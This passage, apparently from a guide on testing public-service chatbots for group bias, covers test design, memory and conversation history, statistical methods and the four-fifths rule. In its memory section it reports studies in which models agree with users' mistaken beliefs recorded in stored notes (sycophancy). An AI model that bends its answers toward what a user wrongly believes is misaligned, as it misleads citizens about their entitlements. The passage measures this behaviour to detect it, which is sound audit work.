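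The question must also suit the cue. The base case about £99,900 works for names, but few cleaners earn that much, so an answer that included a query about the figure might be reasonable. A better question for occupations is "I'm a cleaner and my daughter turns 11 in March. When does our Tax-Free Childcare end?" If the girl is not disabled, the answer is the following September for both a cleaner and an accountant. The two jobs should have the same employment status, because some rules treat self-employed people differently. Age needs particular care, because Weeber and colleagues found that models' answers listed older users as eligible for more benefits, which may sometimes be correct.

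Speakers of each dialect should write or check the test messages, and the dialects should be ones that the service's users speak. A third version of each message, equally informal but not associated with the dialect's speakers, shows whether differences in the answers come from the dialect or just from informality.

The tester should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to guess who wrote each message. If the model never links a name to a group, the lack of a gap is little evidence of how it treats people whose group it does recognise. The tester should also compare the groups with each other as well as with an anonymous message, because Panda and colleagues found that models that guessed usually assumed an anonymous writer was white, male and urban.

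A positive control can be put in the same place as the cue. If the name is in a stored note, the tester can add to the note that the daughter is disabled, which should make the end date five years later. If the date does not change, the model is probably not using the note, and a test that varies the name there would find no effect.

### How many names and cases

Testers often send thousands of messages but use only a few names, which leaves the result dependent on those names. For yes-or-no answers, the margin of error of a group gap is roughly

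1.96 × √(2τ² / k + D / n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effects of different names within a group, k is the number of names per group, D is the disagreement rate between the two versions, and n is the number of pairs, each with a different case. Suppose τ is 3 percentage points and D is 18%.

| Names per group | Pairs of messages | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | ±6.2 points |
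| 2 | 20,000 | ±5.9 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | ±2.6 points |
| 20 | 20,000 | ±2.0 points |

With only two names per group, sending ten times as many messages hardly improves the measurement. Using 20 names per group improves it far more and takes almost no extra work. The same applies to jobs. Comparing one high-status job with one low-status job can't show whether the effect comes from status or from something particular to those jobs.

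Names should come from population records that show how strongly each name is associated with a group. Names from different groups should suggest a similar age and social class, as far as the records allow. The tester should also avoid names with other strong associations, such as "Washington", which is also the name of a city and a president.

### Mistakes that mislead

Some mistakes hide a real gap, and others create one that does not exist.

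| Mistake | Likely result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Using only names that the model barely notices | False reassurance | Add dialect, occupation and stated identity |
| Averaging cues with opposite effects | False reassurance | Report each cue separately, with the range |
| Scoring only tone or vocabulary | False reassurance | Compare the substantive answers |
| Adding a cue that changes a material fact | False alarm | Have readers check the facts in each version |
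| Always listing one group first | False alarm | Use both orders equally often |
| Using scoring software that reacts to the cue | False alarm | Test it on matched texts first |

The order in which two people are presented can affect a model's choice as much as their gender does. In Rozado's experiments on good outcomes, models chose whoever came first in 57.2% of cases. If a tester always put the man first, the order effect alone would look like a 14-point preference for men.

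Scoring software can be just as misleading. Rickman tested three tone-rating programs on the original care records before using them on any summaries. One gave different scores to versions of a record that differed only in gender, so he dropped it. The two he kept barely agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.09, and he had to compare the words in the summaries to find out what had changed.

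## Testing conversation history, memory and personalisation

A citizen's history with a service can enter the prompt by three routes: earlier turns in the same conversation, notes the service has stored about the user, and account data the public body supplies. Suppose a parent asks, "Will a £900 pay rise this tax year affect our Tax-Free Childcare?" The table shows what the model might receive before that question, apart from the service's instructions and guidance.

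| Route | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The parent's previous message, "My wife has just been made redundant. What help can we get?", and the chatbot's full reply |
| Stored notes | "Notes about this user: has a four-year-old. Likes fishing. Prefers short answers." |
| Account data | "Expected adjusted net income this tax year: £99,000. Partner's income: £40,000." |

The redundancy and the incomes are material facts and should affect the answer, but the fishing should not.

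*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many chatbots now paste all their notes about a user into the prompt of each new conversation. Other systems search the notes and add only those that seem to match the question. Researchers have mostly tested earlier turns and stored notes rather than account data, so a public body that gives its model such data will have to rely largely on its own tests.

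### Real conversations before identical questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) ran the largest experiment on how earlier turns affect answers, reported in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset that also records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and religion. They put every conversation before each of 534 fixed questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, US benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. This produced about four million prompts, which they ran on both Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

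The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability of "yes" instead of sampling an answer, which avoids random variation. They tested whether this probability differed between groups, controlling for the type of conversation and, in most comparisons, for other characteristics such as age.

In some subject areas, answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. The average differences were as follows.

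| Subject | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Medical | Both models tended to advise non-White users to seek care more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. They advised older users to do so less often. |
| Legal | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users answers in their favour more often than men. Qwen3 favoured Black users over White users, but not users of mixed ethnicity. |
| Benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users that they were eligible less often than men. |
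| Political | Both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black and older users. |
| Salary | Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users. Llama 3 recommended higher ones to women than to men. The largest gap was just over $400. |

The benefits result is the most relevant to public bodies, since eligibility did not depend on gender in any of those questions.

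With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant, so a significant difference on half of the questions does not mean that half of the answers changed. On the paper's charts, the average gaps for benefits appear to be at most about 0.05 in log-odds, which would move a probability of 50% by a little over one percentage point. A $400 gap is 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. The medical and legal results probably overstate the problem, because Kearney and colleagues chose versions of those questions on which each model was least certain, and a small shift changes those answers most easily. They did not select the benefit questions this way.

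The paper's title attributes the differences to how people talk, but the conversations also differed in topic. Many participants had instructions to discuss their values or something controversial. Someone who has just argued against climate policy may get a conservative answer because the model is agreeing with them, whatever their age or ethnicity. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright, as the researchers acknowledge. Tonneau and colleagues partly addressed this by using one set of conversations that all opened with the same request, and found little or no average gap between Black and White users. However, they did not test benefit questions, so the gender gap in eligibility answers remains unexplained.

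### Names and profiles in memory

In a 2024 OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues tested whether a user's name, which ChatGPT can remember between conversations, affects its answers. They changed the name, kept the request the same, and used a second model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that answers were equally good whatever gender or ethnicity the name suggested, and that about 0.1% of cases showed a harmful stereotype. The rate reached about 1% in some subject areas with older models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes.

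These models are now out of date, and the study was not designed for public services. A benefit answer can leave out the income limit for one group without containing a stereotype. The second model also agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender, where agreement was above 90%.

A fuller profile can affect a model's answers much more than a name can. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote two profiles for each of 30 people, one with wealth and good connections and one with neither. They put a profile in the prompt and gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. The questions were about other people's feelings, such as what Kevin feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion, so the user's circumstances were irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

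| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, which was significant in several of the stronger models. But for Claude and Llama, having any profile mattered much more than which profile it was. Adding an advantaged user's profile lowered Claude's score by about 11 points, and a disadvantaged user's profile lowered it by only about three more. The test had 33 questions after the researchers removed nine, so 11 points equal between three and four questions. A public body that switched on memory could make its answers worse for everybody and hardly notice if it only compared one group with another.

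### Agreeing with what the user once believed

Memory can also preserve a user's mistakes. Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, even when that person is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether stored notes make this worse. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked a question on the same subject. The model received the question alone, with the whole conversation, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the one the user's mistake would suggest.

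| Before the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes were worse than the conversation because they tended to record what the user believed and leave out the chatbot's replies. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). If the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that included both sides, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%.

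A parent might tell a chatbot that Tax-Free Childcare has no income limit, and the chatbot might correct them. If the chatbot stores only "believes the scheme has no income limit", its next answer could repeat the error. Benefit rules have definite answers, so they are probably closer to the science questions than to the moral ones, and an increase of two or three percentage points is a better guess than one of 35. The study's conversations were also synthetic.

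Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts and counted how often the models failed to point out that the user was in the wrong. A memory profile of the student made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more agreeable, but GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the student also made Gemini 9% more agreeable and Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable. A tester who compares a personal history only with an empty session would therefore wrongly attribute all of the change to what the model knew about the person.

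### Notes that have nothing to do with the question

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models use notes about the user appropriately. They gave 18 models 500 cases, each with about ten notes. In some cases, a note from one part of the user's life was irrelevant to the question. In others, a note recorded a belief that should not have affected a factual answer. In a third set, which serves as a positive control, a good answer required using a note. The table shows how often models failed.

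| Model | Used an irrelevant note | Deferred to a stored belief | Did not fully use a relevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers used software to search for cases that made models fail. In the first two columns, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed, so a rate of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed. Comparing the columns is more useful. GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant notes but missed many relevant ones, while Gemini used almost every note it had.

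Filtering the notes involves the same trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes that closely resembled the question, the use of irrelevant notes fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a relevant one rose from 20% to 97%. A looser filter lets more irrelevant notes through. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems often retrieve notes even when the question is unrelated to any earlier topic.

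Citizens may not know what the notes contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about real users, who donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and could have missed other wordings. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive data, most often about health. A public service with this kind of memory would therefore collect demographic cues that citizens never meant to include in later questions. The researchers also judged that only 84% of the notes came directly from what users had said.

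### The case for personalisation

Memory saves people from explaining themselves again. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, some participants used a version that remembered data from a wearable device. One of them said it "didnt need me to explain too much about how I am feeling". Only people with this version praised the chatbot's use of memory or data, but they did not rate its recommendations significantly better. Feeling understood is therefore weak evidence of better advice.

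The stronger argument for personalisation in public services is that account data can make answers more equal. If the service holds a correct figure for a parent's adjusted net income, the answer doesn't depend on whether the parent knew to mention it. Personalisation can also word answers more plainly for people who need that.

The main risk is that a wrong or outdated record produces a wrong answer that looks well informed. Last year's income, for example, may differ from this year's. The chatbot should state any stored fact it relies on, such as "According to your record, you expect to earn £99,000 this tax year", so that the citizen can correct it.

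### Which stored facts may change the answer

To separate legitimate from illegitimate adaptation, a tester can write the stored fact into the question and apply the benefit rule again. If the right answer changes, the fact is material and the service should use it. If the right answer stays the same, the service may change the wording of its answer but must not change the substance.

| Stored information | Substantive answer | Wording |
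|---|---|---|
| Expects £99,500 this tax year | May change | No reason to change |
| Had £99,500 last year | Should not change, but the chatbot may ask for this year's figure | No reason to change |
| Likes fishing | Must not change | No reason to change |
| Prefers simple English | Must not change | May change |
| Once thought there was no income limit | Must not change | May explain the limit more fully |

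The rule applies to each question separately, because income can decide a childcare claim but is irrelevant to renewing a passport. It also applies to the specific fact rather than to a whole category such as hobbies. If the parent sells the fish, for example, the hobby may bring in income and become material.

Plainer wording must keep every required fact. A simple version for a parent who expects £99,900 might read: "You keep it. You will lose it if your adjusted net income goes over £100,000 this tax year. That means your pay and other taxable income, minus some things like pension payments." Deleting the last two sentences would make the answer easier to read but much less useful. Xu and colleagues found that models leave out key content when they simplify, which suggests that this is a real danger.

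Some developers let users' preferences decide when a chatbot should use its memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a model on such preferences. This is reasonable for many everyday uses. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests when systems should not use what they remember, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that should not mention the user's interest in cosmetic surgery, which users can judge well. But their preferences are a poor guide to answers about entitlements, because most parents would prefer to hear that they keep the scheme, whether or not it is true.

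### A test for history and memory

A tester can use the full message from the base case, which states an income of £99,000 and a £900 rise, and change only what comes before it. The last three rows of the table use a shorter message that leaves out the parent's income.

| Condition | What the service has before the question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Nothing | Keeps the scheme |
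| Unrelated talk | Three turns about parking near a town hall | Keeps the scheme |
| Talk that suggests identity | The same turns, but about a mosque | Keeps the scheme |
| Talk that suggests another identity | The same turns, but about a church | Keeps the scheme |
| Memory on, irrelevant note | "Likes fishing" | Keeps the scheme |
| Memory on, material note | "Expects £99,000 this tax year" | Keeps the scheme |
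| Memory on, positive control | "Expects £99,500 this tax year" | Loses the scheme |
| Memory off | The £99,500 note is still saved | Asks for the income, or explains the limit |

Comparing answers in the fresh session with those in the town hall condition measures the effect of having any history, and comparing the mosque and church conditions measures the group gap. If the chatbot mentions £99,500 in the last condition, switching memory off has not worked. As with names, the tester needs many different conversations for each condition and should run each conversation several times.

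A service with memory may store the test question, so the second run no longer has the same input as the first. Every run therefore needs a new account or an emptied memory. Bensal and colleagues kept a separate store for each case and waited until the memory system had finished writing its notes before asking the question. The tester should also save the notes that reached the model. If an answer is wrong, these notes will show whether the service stored a false fact or the model misused a true one.

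The best way to test the effect of earlier turns is to replay a saved conversation, including the chatbot's replies, so that every run starts from the same text. A smaller live test is still useful because, in real use, the chatbot's first reply can vary and affect the next one. Some histories should also be long. Conversations in Kearney and colleagues' experiment averaged 3.4 turns, whereas the students in Jain and colleagues' study built up about 34,000 tokens in two weeks.

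## Separating random differences from differences between groups

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 benefit cases in two versions, one from a cleaner and one from an accountant, and 38 of the pairs get different decisions. The model may be biased against cleaners, or it may be making random errors, in which case two copies of the cleaner's version would disagree about as often. To tell which, the tester has to measure how often the decision changes when the same version is sent twice, and count how many of the 38 differences favour the accountant and how many favour the cleaner.

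### Which way the differences point

Audits of medical models often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a decision changes when only the patient's group changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decisions change when the input stays the same. The researchers ran 16 invented patient cases through six models, in most cases ten times each, and recorded six decisions per patient. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across the six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

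A flip rate of 8% could therefore be pure chance, but it could also hide a real gap. As with the fluent and halting childcare questions, a disadvantage of ten percentage points adds only one point to the disagreement rate. A tester who repeats only one version can miss even that increase. Suppose a model approves a case in 80% of runs for the cleaner and 90% for the accountant. Two runs of the cleaner's version would disagree 32% of the time, but one run of each version would disagree only 26% of the time, so comparing these two rates would show no sign of a problem.

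McNemar's test avoids this by using only the pairs that differ and counting how many favour each person. If the job has no effect, each of the 38 pairs is equally likely to favour the cleaner or the accountant. Chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 13 about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 26 to 12 about 3% of the time. These percentages are p-values. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so only the 26 to 12 split is significant. With that split, the gap between the groups is 14 cases in 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points.

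The test can miss effects that cancel out, so the tester should report the disagreement rate as well.

Running the same case again does not add a new case to the sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 4,320 comparisons with the main model, but these came from only 16 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8.7% is wide, from 5.6% to 11.7%. An earlier attempt with four cases gave 13.6% and ranked the six decisions differently.

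Some auditors now account for random variation in their study designs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports run-to-run variation next to its estimates of bias. Its researchers also used the same random seed for both versions of each case, which removes some of the chance differences.

### An audit of 1,000 bank complaints

Priest's audit of customers' complaints about banks measured differences between groups and individual differences in the same cases. The audit also supplied the repeat figures for GPT-4o-mini and Jev. The complaints came from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three socioeconomic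 levels.

Priest first explored 2,000 complaints. He then wrote down his main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 complaints that no model had yet rewritten or decided. These held-out complaints produced 72,000 rewrites. Anyone who searches enough data will find patterns that are only noise, but those patterns should disappear in new data.

Three systems chose whether complaints should lead to no action, a correction without money or a monetary remedy. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each decided the complaints it had rewritten, and the decision model Jev decided both sets.

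The controls show how far Jev's probabilities moved when different things changed. A nine-point shift means that nine percentage points of probability moved from some options to others.

| Difference between the two inputs | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None (same text again) | 2.1 points |
| Options in reverse order | 5.8 points |
| Other model's rewrite, same style | 9.1 points |
| Other model's rewrite, different style | 9.2 points |

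Almost all of the 9.2 points come from the rewording itself. Without the third row, an auditor might have attributed them all to the writer's apparent age, education or status.

### Small gaps, frequent disagreements

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies. The kind of place made no detectable difference. On the held-out complaints, no gap between groups in the share of monetary remedies exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The largest was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 points, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.83. But when Priest added the exploratory complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low status was 0.84 points, with an interval reaching 1.11, so the true gaps may exceed half a point.

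Individual complaints fared less well.

| System | Monetary remedies | Two styles get different monetary decisions | Complaints on which the 36 styles do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match each GPT model | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group gap but add up in a disagreement rate.

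A disagreement rate of 3.8% sounds low partly because few complaints win money. If GPT-4o-mini gave money to a random 8.6% of complaints, two versions of a complaint would get different outcomes 15.7% of the time (2 × 0.086 × 0.914), so the actual rate is about a quarter of that. But in half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version wins money and the second does not. Since 8.6% of versions win, about 22% of winning complaints (1.9 / 8.6) would have lost if written in another style.

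Phrasing doesn't explain all of the 3.8%, since about 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's remedies changed even in the repeat test. The 2.8% can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8%, because it also counts changes between the two remedies that involve no money.

### Dividing up the variation

A variance-component analysis estimates how much each source contributes to the total variation. Suppose Jev gives one complaint these probabilities of a monetary remedy:

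| Style | Rewrite by GPT-4o-mini | Rewrite by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| College | 13% | 29% |
| High school | 11% | 27% |

The mean of the four percentages is 20%. The college style adds one percentage point and the high-school style subtracts one, whichever model did the rewriting. Rewriting with GPT-5-mini adds eight points, and rewriting with GPT-4o-mini subtracts eight. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (49 + 81 + 81 + 49) / 4 = 65. The style contributes 1² = 1 and the rewriting model 8² = 64, so the style accounts for 1/65 of the variance, or about 1.5%.

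Priest did this with 432 scores per complaint, from 36 styles, two rewriting models and six orders of the options.

| Source of variation within a complaint | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Style, where both models' rewrites show the same effect | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the options and run-to-run variation | 12% |

Squaring makes small effects look smaller. In the invented example, the gap between the styles is an eighth of the gap between the rewriting models, but squaring turns that into a 64th. Most of the 1.6% isn't a gap between groups, though. About 1.5% came from styles that helped some complaints and hurt others, and only 0.04% came from styles that moved all complaints in the same direction.

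The 39% could include more style effects. Each model wrote only one rewrite per style, so an effect that appeared in only one model's rewrites could not be told apart from chance wording. The shares also describe Jev's probabilities, not the GPT models' decisions. The 47% is probably the most useful number for a tester, because a test that gets all its rewrites from one model would miss that source of variation.

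### Checking the facts

As positive controls, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints into two versions, one in which the customer had proof of a costly bank error and one in which the problem was the customer's own fault. This change in the facts shifted GPT-4o-mini's remedies by 49 times its largest style gap. The ratio was 75 for Jev and 387 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high because its style gaps were tiny, not because it responded more to the facts. The edits were blunt, so a system that passes this test responds to large changes in the facts but might still miss that an income is one pound over a limit.

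Some rewrites may also have changed the facts, which would make some of the different decisions correct. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare 40 original complaints with all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of each. Claude flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, but they rarely flagged the same rewrites. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The true rate of material changes is therefore uncertain, and people would have to read a sample of the rewrites to settle it.

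Changes to the facts in the rewrites do not seem to explain much of the disagreement. When Priest kept only rewrites that neither model had flagged and whose dollar amounts matched the original, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on those complaints fell from 5.0% to 4.7%.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

The education and status gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features. One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain, polite style before another model decides it. Priest tested this on 500 of the held-out complaints, again in 36 styles each.

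For GPT-4o-mini, it cut the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%, while the model stayed about as sensitive to the facts as before. These gaps were measured on a scale from 0 for no action to 2 for money. In monetary decisions alone, the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the status gap fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the effect.

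For Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps. Older and college-educated styles went from slightly ahead to behind by nearly as much. The rewriting had removed most traces of the original grammar but only some of the original vocabulary, so what was left could still affect Jev's results. Averaging the results over three standard styles brought Jev's gaps close to zero.

Standardising did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. Even a majority vote across the three styles reduced the disagreement rate only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Priest plausibly suggests that this is because a standardised text is itself another paraphrase. It removes some of what the original styles had in common but adds chance wording of its own.

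Standardising the texts has other drawbacks. At least one of the two checking models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewriting also made complaints less emotional, which could hide a sign that someone is vulnerable. Priest recommends using the standard version only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review. A public body that tries this should repeat the whole audit afterwards, given what happened with Jev.

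The sizes of these effects may not carry over to public services. The complaints were about American companies, and the two GPT models are small. The styles are a model's imitations of how groups write, not samples of real writing, and did not include dialect, race or gender. The study also had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it can't show which of two conflicting decisions was wrong.

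The prompt also told the systems that banks take no action on 66% of complaints and pay money on 3%. This probably discouraged monetary remedies, and answers can disagree less often when an outcome is rare. A benefit that about half of applicants receive could have a much higher disagreement rate.

### How many cases a test needs

To plan a test, the tester should choose the smallest gap worth finding and the chance of finding it, called the power of the test. A power of 80% is conventional. If the tester gives different cases to each group, the number of cases needed per group is roughly

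n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / g²

where p is the base rate (the share of cases with the outcome in question) and g is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In a paired test, the number of pairs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / g²

where D is the disagreement rate between the two versions. The table uses GPT-4o-mini's figures from the complaints audit, a base rate of 8.6% and a disagreement rate of 3.8%.

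| Gap to detect | Different cases, per group | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 49,000 | 12,000 pairs |
| 1 point | 12,000 | 3,000 pairs |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 750 pairs |

For the half-point gap, the paired test needs about 24,000 decisions instead of 98,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why pairing is more efficient. The variance of a difference between two results is

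Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

and the last term, the covariance, is large when both results depend on the same case. A hopeless complaint loses in either style, so comparing its two versions removes that source of noise.

Priest detected a gap of 0.47 points with only 1,000 complaints because each complaint had 18 versions at each level of education, and averaging them removed much of the noise from wording. One pair per complaint would have given a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But each extra version helps less than the one before, and extra versions can't make up for too few kinds of case, just as extra messages can't make up for too few names.

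Some groups may be too small to support any conclusion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a system that refuses 40% of people overall. In a group of ten, it would have to refuse eight for the result to be significant. In a group of three, even three refusals would not be significant, because they would happen by chance 6.4% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this a "no-power zone" and points out that a fixed threshold for the gap between groups tends to flag noise in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

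Standard error bars also fail on small tests. If no pair differs in a test of 15 cases, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a larger test might find differences. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

### False alarms

An audit that compares many groups will find some gaps by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons of how five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, treated names in hiring, lending and medical triage. If there were no real gaps and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶).

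Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. If only one of 36 p-values is low, it has to be below about 0.14% (5% divided by 36) instead of 5%. None of the 36 gaps was statistically significant after the correction. This does not prove that the models were fair, and Vohra and Ravikiran found weak signs of a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings. To check what their test could miss, they planted artificial disparities in the data. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

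In a side test with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule for assigning names mistakenly gave the Black names weaker applications. Applications with Black names got an average rating of 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, a gap that looked like clear discrimination. After Vohra and Ravikiran gave every group the same applications, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. A tester who analyses only part of a test should check that each group still has the same cases.

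A model grader can produce false alarms too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested four graders that looked for bias in answers by adding typing errors and informal spelling to the text. The graders changed their verdict from neutral to biased more often than the reverse, by a factor of 120 in the worst case. Nobody checked the original verdicts, so the errors may have helped the graders notice real bias. Even so, the result is another reason to check a grader on matched texts before using it.

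### When a gap is large enough to matter

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. Judge Kayatta's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a US case about drug tests for police officers, gives the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. That result is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra tail per thousand flips. No formula can decide whether a difference has practical significance, meaning that it is large enough to matter. Kayatta points out that a small rise in mild side effects may be acceptable when the same rise in deaths is not.

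A public body can instead set a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, based on how many people a gap would affect and how badly. With a million cases from each group, a gap of 0.47 percentage points means 4,700 people. The tester then compares the confidence interval for the gap with the margin.

| Interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 points | A real gap, smaller than the margin |
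| −0.3 to 0.4 points | No gap found, and any gap is smaller than the margin |
| −1.5 to 2.0 points | The test was too small |
| 1.2 to 2.4 points | A real gap, larger than the margin |

Ordinary significance tests give the same result for the second and third rows, although only the second is reassuring. An equivalence test distinguishes them by checking whether the interval, usually the 90% interval, lies entirely inside the margin. Priest used a margin of one point but chose it after seeing his results, so he treats it only as a benchmark. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their margin before running the extra tests, setting it to the size of the gaps in the earlier study they were checking.

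### The four-fifths ratio

Many fairness audits use the four-fifths ratio as a ready-made margin. Under the 2024 edition of the employment guidelines of the EEOC, the US agency for equal employment, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold.

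The ratio depends heavily on the base rate. Kayatta imagines a police force that dismisses 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. The force passes the four-fifths test because 82% of black officers keep their jobs, which is more than four fifths of the 100% rate for white officers. But if the force gives a pay rise to 1% of white officers and 0.6% of black officers, it fails, although only a handful of people are affected. The result can also depend on whether the ratio compares passes or failures. In the Boston case, about 1.3% of tests on black officers and 0.3% of those on white officers were positive for cocaine. The ratio of pass rates is 99%, which looks harmless, but black officers were nearly five times as likely to fail.

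The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With a base rate of 8.6%, 500 cases per group and no real gap, chance alone would put one group's rate below four fifths of the other's about 28% of the time. With 50,000 cases per group, a real gap of half a percentage point would give a ratio of about 94% and easily pass. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule often produces large errors, both false alarms and misses.

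Under the EEOC guidelines, smaller differences can still matter, and larger ones may not if they rest on too few people. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2022) criticises computer scientists for dropping these qualifications and treating the ratio as the legal definition of discrimination. The ratio's official status is also in doubt. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent a rule for White House review in October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines.

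The ratio also does not measure individual consistency. In the complaints audit, GPT-4o-mini's education gap gives a ratio of about 95%, which passes comfortably, yet complainants who won would have lost about one time in five if they had written in another style.

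## Reducing variation through server settings and repeated runs

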